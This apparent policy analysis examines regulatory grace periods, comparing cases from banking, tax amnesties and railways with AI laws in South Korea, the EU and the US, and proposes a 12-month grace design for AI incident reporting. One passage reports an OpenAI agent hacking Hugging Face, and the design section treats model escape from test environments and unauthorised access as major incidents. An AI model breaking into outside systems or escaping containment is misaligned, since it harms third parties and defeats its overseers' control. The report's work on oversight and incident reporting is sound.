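By early December 2026, the ministry did not appear to have announced whether it would start enforcing the Act in January or extend the relief. The latest official statements do not specify when companies could first be fined. On 6 November the presidential committee on AI strategy adopted a framework for future AI laws. Its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said that ministries should build on the Basic Act so that companies could predict what the law would require, 조 reported. Ten days later the government said that it would adjust the Act to support business innovation, according to a headline on the site that carried 김's article.

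Opinions about the next step follow people's interests fairly closely. The cloud company AWS, which sells AI services in Korea, praised the first year's emphasis on guidance over punishment as an example for other countries (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*). Lee, who studies cyber risk, wants the ministry to phase in penalties instead of extending the relief, and to raise the maximum fine. Phasing in penalties would suit the current rules, because the duty to tell people they are using a chatbot is much clearer than the definition of high-impact AI.

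That difference also offers a way to test the two accounts in 2027. If unclear rules held companies back, most should already label their chatbots but lag on the high-impact duties. If doubt about enforcement held them back, compliance should be incomplete even for duties that are clear and cheap to meet, until the ministry punishes someone.

| Observation in 2027 | Favours the capacity account | Favours the credibility account |
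|---|---|---|
| Chatbot notices and image labels just before penalties begin | Most products already have them | Many lack them, and the number jumps after the first fine |
| Dates on companies' high-impact assessments | Spread through 2026 | Bunched around the first investigations |
| Requests for more relief | They fade as the ministry clarifies the rules | They continue even for duties that are already clear |
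| A repeat of the start-up survey | Far more companies feel ready | Little has changed, and companies expect another extension |

Companies that also sell in Europe could distort the result, because the European Union now requires chatbot notices and marks on AI-generated content. They might use the same labels in both markets even if they don't expect the Korean ministry to enforce its rules. Researchers should therefore look separately at companies that sell only in Korea, because fear of European fines can't explain their compliance.

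If the ministry extends the relief only for the high-impact duties, and sets a fixed end and a date for the missing definitions, companies would have definite dates to prepare for. The ministry could not easily cite a lack of guidance to justify another "at least a year" of relief from every duty, since companies have had instructions for labelling a chatbot since January 2026.

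## What the cases share and which design features limit the damage

The table below compares all the cases. The last column rates only the evidence on whether the relief changed how fully firms later complied. A study can be convincing about pollution or house prices but provide no evidence on later compliance.

| Case | Type of relief | End date fixed in advance? | Conditions | Reporting or inspection during the relief | Enforcement afterwards | Later compliance as measured | Evidence on later compliance |
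|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US savings and loans, 1982–89 | Forbearance | No | Few | Yes, under looser capital rules | Closures from 1989, stricter law from 1991 | Not measured | None |
| Indian bank loans, 2008–15 | Forbearance | Only from 2013 | Vague; banks judged themselves | Yes, but bad loans stayed hidden | Asset quality review from 2015 | No significant fall in lending to weak firms within a year | Weak; short follow-up |
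| US pandemic policy on pollution, 2020 | Announced non-enforcement | Not at first | The pandemic had to cause the breach | Much routine reporting excused | Normal policy resumed | Not measured | None |
| US livestock farms, since 2005 | Promise not to sue | No | A penalty payment and help funding a study | Monitoring at 25 farms | Not begun | No measure possible yet | None |
| US state tax amnesties, 1980–2012 | Amnesty | Yes, but 30 of 39 states held more than one | Payment | Yes | Varied | Listed firms' state tax rate 0.64 points lower after one amnesty, 1.25 after three or more | Moderate |
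| Dominican tax debts, 2020–21 | Amnesty | Yes, then extended | Part payment | Yes | Not studied | No detectable fall among people urged to join | Weak; imprecise, and tests only the messages |
| Property tax in an Argentine municipality | Amnesty | Limited offer | Payment, with instalments allowed | Yes | Not studied | On-time payment up about 2 points | Moderate; one municipality |
| Car tax in Tuscany, 2016–18 | Repeated amnesties | Limited offers | Payment | Yes | Not studied | Participants paid about 5 points less of new overdue bills | Weak; leaves out people who caught up |
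| US train control, 2015–20 | Postponement | Yes | Hardware, radio spectrum, training | Yes, with published results | Fines for missed interim targets | All required track equipped on time | Good measurement, no comparison group |
| French cookie banners, 2019–21 | Announced non-enforcement | Not at first; firm from October 2020 | Only practices that the old guidance allowed | Yes, under the older rules | 94 orders and large fines | Banners meeting a study's criteria rose from 0 to 61% | Good measurement, no comparison group |
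| New York hiring tools, 2023 | Announced non-enforcement | Yes, but moved | None | No | Weak, by complaint | 14 of 267 employers had posted an audit | Weak; true rate unknown |
| EU general-purpose models, 2025–26 | Grace period in the law | Yes, and kept | None | Voluntary talks | Formal requests within three weeks | Summaries for about 64% of models thought to need one | Weak; disputed count |
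| EU high-risk systems | Postponement | Yes | None | No | Not due | Too early | None |
| Colorado's AI law | Two postponements, then a new law | Yes, but moved | None | No | Not due | Too early | None |
| South Korea's AI law, since 2026 | Announced non-enforcement | No; "at least a year" | None | Only after serious harm | Undecided | Too early | None |

The authority's actions after the relief seem to matter more than the type of relief. French websites and New York employers both benefited from announced non-enforcement whose end date slipped. The French regulator then inspected and fined companies, while New York's waited for complaints, and only the French record shows a large improvement in compliance. In India, too, the larger change came with an inspection. The pattern has exceptions, since many AI companies published their training-data summaries before the European Commission had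 punished anyone.

These cases are the ones that left records, not a random sample, and a regulator that enforces a rule is also more likely to measure the results. The railways and the French websites had several advantages at once, including a firm final date, continued checking and a duty that was easy to verify. Nine design features, each present or absent, give 512 combinations, far more than 15 cases can distinguish. The argument for each feature below therefore rests mainly on firms' incentives, and the cases serve as a check.

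### An end date that is hard to move

Writing the start date for penalties into the original law raises *q*, a firm's estimate of the chance of enforcement, if the authority keeps to that date, as the European Commission did for general-purpose models. But Congress also wrote the railways' 2015 deadline into law. That August the Federal Railroad Administration reported to Congress that most railways would miss it (*Positive Train Control Status Report*, 2015), and Congress postponed it in October. Legislators who set a date years ahead have to guess how long the work will take, and if they allow too little time, they must either penalise firms for missing a deadline they could not meet or postpone the deadline.

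India's relief for banks had no effective limit on renewal. According to *Under the Rug*, an article from the Indian School of Business, the central bank meant the relief to be temporary but kept extending it after the economy began to recover in 2010–11. *Medicine Or An Addictive Drug?* (Mannil, Nishesh and Tantri, 2020) describes how banks paid higher dividends out of profits that the relaxed rules had inflated, so they were still short of capital after the crisis and the regulator felt forced to continue the relief. *When emergency medicine becomes a staple diet* (Mannil, Nishesh and Tantri, 2024) attributes the continuation to political considerations. The Government of India (2021) later concluded that such relief should stop at the first opportunity.

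A promise not to repeat an amnesty is easy to make. Shevlin and colleagues note that American states often advertised a tax amnesty as a one-time chance, yet most states that held one later held another, on average ten years after the first. In the Dominican experiment, the "last chance" message raised participation by 1.07 percentage points and a plain reminder raised it by 0.99, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gil and colleagues did, however, find a strong response to the "last chance" message among large employers.

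A legal ban on renewal is more believable. When the American government created an agency in 1989 to wind up failed savings and loans, it barred the agency from giving them further assistance to stay open. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City cites this ban as an example of a policy that discouraged risk-taking.

A ban on renewals leaves no room for real emergencies. A law could instead let the legislature vote for one short renewal when the cause is outside the control of both the industry and the regulator. It should also forbid officials to grant the same relief informally. The TikTok statute had a strict procedure for a single extension, and the president avoided it by ordering the Justice Department not to enforce the law.

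### Milestones

A firm that must show progress every few months cannot safely wait to see whether the final deadline will hold. The regulator can also enforce smaller requirements before it has to enforce the final deadline. In 2017, more than a year before the railways' next deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration fined some of them for missing their own hardware targets for 2016. It also sent letters of concern to railways and state governors, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

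The milestones took time to work. In September 2017, 12 railways still reported having installed less than half of their hardware. The federal government had also provided about $925 million in grants and nearly $1.4 billion in loans, which may explain some of the progress that appears to come from the milestones.

Milestones also work better when an outsider can check them. Indian banks decided for themselves whether a borrower deserved relief, which made the condition nearly worthless. An inspector can see whether a locomotive has a computer, but a milestone such as "has adopted a safety procedure" can be met with a document that nobody follows. The written certificate that each railway had to file made someone responsible for checking whether the railway's claim was true.

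The firm must submit a filing at every milestone, and the regulator must review it. For a rule that covers thousands of small businesses, the expense could exceed the benefit. The expense is much easier to justify for the few companies that train the most advanced AI models.

### Reporting and inspection while fines are suspended

A regulator can suspend fines and still monitor firms. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, began a round of website inspections in October 2020 under its earlier guidelines and planned to check compliance with the new rules from 1 April 2021, the day after the grace period ended, according to Hogan Lovells' *CNIL Publishes FAQ Clarifying Cookie Use* (2021). South Korea's ministry suspended investigations as well as fines, so it will not already be inspecting firms when enforcement begins.

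The American pandemic policy is the clearest warning because it let companies stop monitoring without telling the agency or the public, an objection raised in NRDC's *EPA’s Policy of Ignoring Pollution Comes to an End*. Researchers therefore cannot study what the facilities that used the relief did later.

Throughout the relief, Indian banks filed accounts that concealed their bad loans, so a regulator needs to compare some reports with the underlying records.

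Firms may reasonably fear that their own reports will be used against them once fines resume. The law could bar the regulator from punishing a breach that a firm disclosed during the grace period, but still let the regulator use the information to decide whom to inspect. This protection has to be in the statute, because American courts seldom protect people who rely on an official's promise. The protection would let some careless firms escape punishment for early breaches, and it should not cover deliberate harm.

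### Severe hazards

Relief gives firms time to learn unfamiliar rules, but that is a poor reason to excuse them from precautions that could save lives. The American pandemic policy therefore gave no relief from duties to prevent and report spills, and South Korea's ministry can still investigate deaths and other serious social harm.

The Korean exception takes effect only after harm has occurred. A better exception would name the dangerous activity, so that the duty applies before anything goes wrong. For example, a duty to contain a model during testing could stay fully enforceable during any grace period. According to Constantin, the European AI Office's first requests to developers of advanced models asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

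Companies also have to notice an exclusion, and some may have missed the one for spill reports in the American policy. Each hazard added to the list of exclusions reduces the relief for everyone, and a vague entry such as "serious harm" leaves companies unsure whether they have any relief.

### Deadlines for the regulator

An unprepared regulator gives firms their best argument for more time. The European Union's missing technical standards are the main example, but its member states were also late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高雅, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for supervising the AI market.

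A legislature can set dates for publishing guidance and hiring inspectors, but it has no obvious way to punish a regulator that misses them. Extending the firms' deadline by a day for each day the regulator is late rewards anyone in the industry who can slow the regulator's work, even though it seems fair.

A default rule avoids this. The law itself would contain a simple form or test method, which applies unless the regulator has published a better one by a set date. Earthjustice wanted something similar for American livestock farms when it asked the EPA to adopt its imperfect estimates and improve them later. However, a crude default may measure the wrong thing, and firms may have to redo their work when a better method arrives.

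### Automatic consequences and early cases

An official who decides on the day of the deadline whether to enforce a rule will often find a good reason to wait. An automatic consequence removes that decision. Prompt corrective action applied this approach to American banks, and troubled banks rebuilt their capital faster in the years after it began.

But banks can put off that action by recognising their losses slowly, and any trigger that depends on a firm's own figures has this weakness. Automatic rules also treat honest mistakes harshly, and a legislature may cancel a severe penalty that would hit a whole industry at once. Small consequences are more likely to survive, such as a public list of firms that missed a milestone, or a modest daily charge that starts after firms have had a short time to correct the problem. Officials can keep their discretion over large fines.

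Early enforcement cases improve compliance mainly among firms that the regulator does not punish. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005), the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that an additional fine against an American pulp or paper mill reduced water-pollution violations across the state's mills by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of the effect came from the regulator's stronger reputation.

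Research on tax amnesties suggests that reputation can affect even duties that the relief never covered. *Are State Tax Amnesty Programs Associated with Financial Reporting Irregularities?* found that companies in states with an amnesty were more likely to start misreporting their accounts while the amnesty was open. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, described research that found the odds of a company beginning deliberate misreporting were 38.9 per cent lower in the first year after an amnesty and 36 per cent lower in the second. One of the researchers suggested that the fall was due to the stricter enforcement that usually follows an amnesty. The researchers did not test that explanation directly in the reported comparison, and states do not choose the timing of amnesties at random, but the two findings fit the idea that firms watch what the authority does next.

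Public statements have less force than enforcement cases. In September 2026 a European Commission spokesman said that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By late November, the Commission did not appear to have fined any provider. But rushing to bring cases also has risks. The quickest cases to win concern missing paperwork, which may have little to do with danger, and losing the first case in court could damage the regulator more than bringing it late.

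### Protection for firms that prepared early

A firm that prepares on time can lose money if the rules then change, as some did in Colorado and New York. In the earlier calculation, a company that expected narrower duties after a delay prepared only if *q* was above 0.30. Suppose that the law promises to accept good-faith work done under draft guidance for a year after the final rules appear, and that this saves the company 0.5 million in repeated work. Preparing early then costs 1.5 million instead of 2 million. With later costs of 0.74 million, the threshold falls to

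(1.5 − 0.74)/(5 − 0.74) = 0.18.

The company now prepares even if it thinks a delay is much more likely than not.

None of the cases tests such a promise. The nearest example is the European AI Office's first round of copyright and transparency requests. These went especially to companies that had skipped its voluntary talks or had not published a training-data summary, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Protection of this kind also keeps inferior early work in use for longer and favours large companies that can afford to start before the rules are final. Putting an expiry date on the protection limits both problems.

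### Warnings, penalties and responsive regulation

Several of these features resemble a well-known theory of enforcement. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that a regulator should begin with persuasion and escalate only when a firm does not cooperate. They picture the options as a pyramid, with advice at the wide base because regulators use it most, then warning letters, then fines, and loss of a licence at the narrow top. Persuasion works because everyone knows the higher levels exist.

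A soft launch fits this theory because the regulator starts with the mildest measures but can escalate. Announced non-enforcement does not fit, because the regulator has said it will not escalate whatever the firm does. If it has also suspended investigations, it cannot tell which firms are cooperating.

Research that compares warnings with penalties generally supports keeping the upper levels of enforcement available. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from sanctions without a fine. In the Dominican experiment, a plain reminder raised the average payment by $19, which could be due to chance, while the message that mentioned prison raised it by $491. Both messages were only words, so the difference came from the penalty that the second one described.

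DataGuidance's *France* (2021) reported that the first formal notices in France brought every recipient into compliance. But each notice carried the threat of a fine, and the CNIL had already fined Google and Amazon.

Moving up the pyramid takes repeated contact, which is a problem for AI because a single failure by an advanced model could do great harm before the regulator reaches the second level. Ayres and Braithwaite's approach allows a regulator to start higher when the risk is severe. The CNIL started higher with the largest digital companies, taking them straight to sanction proceedings, but its stated reason was that they must have known about the new rules and had the means to comply.

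### Staying silent about weak enforcement

A regulator without staff or finished guidance will not enforce much, whatever it announces. Saying so is more honest than staying silent, and it treats firms equally, because large companies with well-connected lawyers would probably find out anyway. It also warns customers and other regulators that they may need to protect themselves. This is a serious objection to the view that announcing relief is always a mistake.

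Silence about non-enforcement preserves some deterrence. By September 2024 New York City had brought no action under its hiring law, but some employers had stopped using automated tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). They might have kept the tools if the city had announced that it would not enforce the law. Dropping the tools may not have been a good result, since the law required employers to audit them, and a fair tool may be better than whatever replaced it.

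The deterrent effect of silence also fades. Suppose a firm at first thinks there is an even chance that the regulator is active, and that an active regulator would produce a visible case in any quarter with a probability of 30 per cent. After *n* quarters without a case, the firm's belief that the regulator is active falls to

0.7ⁿ/(1 + 0.7ⁿ).

That is 19 per cent after one year and 5 per cent after two. An announcement immediately brings the expected chance of punishment close to zero, but it also lets the regulator state when enforcement will start and what firms must do until then, which silent non-enforcement does not.

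A regulator may do better to say nothing if the gap will last only a few weeks. If it will last a year, the regulator should announce the relief, provided it can also commit to an end date and keep collecting information. Otherwise, it gives up deterrence and gets little in return. A regulator can also publish its priorities without ruling out enforcement against any violation, as Colorado's attorney general did by promising to concentrate on egregious and intentional violations.

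### Deadlines without usable standards

The opposite worry is that strict deadlines produce only paperwork. If nobody has defined what makes a bias audit or risk assessment good, a firm under pressure will buy whatever document satisfies the inspector. At least one auditor in New York tested a hiring tool with random numbers, which supports this concern.

Delaying penalties does not guarantee substantive compliance. Large AI companies had a year without penalties to prepare their training-data summaries, and many of the summaries were still vague. A better approach is for the law to delay only the parts of a duty that depend on an unfinished technical method and make the rest binding at once. A company needs no technical standard to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot, keep a log or report that a model has broken into someone else's computer. This approach takes more careful drafting,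 and companies have to follow two timetables.

### A 12-month grace period for incident reports

Safety incident reporting is a good subject for a worked design because the EU reportedly learned of one serious incident from a company blog post. 高雅 reported that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained about this after an OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026.

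Suppose a law requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report major and minor incidents. Major incidents are deaths or serious injuries, unauthorised access to outside systems, a model's escape from its test environment, and the theft of a model. Minor incidents include safeguard failures that cause no harm. The law covers unreleased models, so it avoids the current European dispute over whether testing is exempt.

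From the first day, developers must report major incidents within 72 hours or face full penalties. They must also keep a log of every incident, preserve the evidence and admit inspectors. Lying to the regulator or hiding an incident is punishable throughout. For 12 months, the law suspends only the fines for late or incomplete reports of minor incidents.

This division encourages honesty. Suppose a company discovers a minor incident after the reporting deadline, and hiding it carries a 10 per cent chance of a 5 million fine, an expected cost of 0.5 million. If the fine for reporting late is 0.8 million, a company that considers only the money will hide the incident. If the regulator suspends the fine for late reporting, the company will report it. When the grace period ends, the fine for a late but voluntary report should still be below 0.5 million, unless inspections have made hiding riskier.

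Each company has to meet four milestones to keep the relief.

| End of month | What the company must have done | How the regulator checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Registered, named a responsible executive and filed its reporting procedure | Reads the filing and calls the executive |
| 6 | Trained its testing and security staff and opened its log to inspection | Compares the log with a sample of internal test records |
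| 9 | Reported a mock incident correctly within 15 days | Sends the details without warning |
| 12 | Reported the quarter's minor incidents within 15 days and certified in writing that the system works | Checks the certificate against the log |

Every quarter, the company must also file either a count of its incidents or a signed statement that it had none, and filing neither is a breach. In New York, by contrast, a missing audit could mean either that an employer had broken the law or that the law did not apply.

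A company that misses a milestone has 30 days to catch up. If it doesn't, it automatically loses the relief, and fines apply to any late report from then on. Hiding a major incident, filing a false statement or punishing an employee who reports a problem ends the relief at once. Other companies keep theirs, so the regulator never has to choose between excusing the whole industry and punishing all of it.

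The law includes a basic reporting form, which applies if the regulator has not issued a better one by the first day. A company that builds its system around either form may keep using that form for a year after any change. Only the legislature can extend the grace period, only once and by at most three months, and an unprepared industry is not a permitted reason.

The regulator publishes three reports.

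- At month 6, it lists which companies have met each milestone and gives the number of incidents by type across the industry. It also says how many inspectors it has hired against its target and answers the questions that companies ask most often.
- At month 12, it confirms that the relief has ended and names any company that lost it early. It publishes the results of the mock incidents and the typical delay in reporting for each quarter, which will serve as the baseline for judging enforcement.
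- At month 15, it reports how many logs it has checked since the relief ended, what it found, and every notice and fine. It compares reporting delays with those of the grace period and says which definitions still cause confusion.

Incident figures should not be used to rank companies, because a ranking would punish those that look hard for problems and therefore find more of them. The American railways' quarterly updates had a related limitation because they relied on the railways' own figures, as the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) noted. Inspections, mock incidents and reports from outside victims would make the AI figures easier to trust.

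The design has drawbacks. With 15 developers, the regulator would receive 60 quarterly statements a year and run at least 15 inspections and 15 mock incidents, so it would need technical staff before the first day. A company could also prepare well for a mock incident and still miss a real one. And 15 companies are too few for precise statistics, especially if incidents are rare.

The regulator could still use the figures to improve the next grace period. If reporting delays shrink steadily from month 3 to month 12, companies were probably using the time to build their systems. If delays barely change until the first notices go out after month 12, the regulator has reason to shorten the next grace period.
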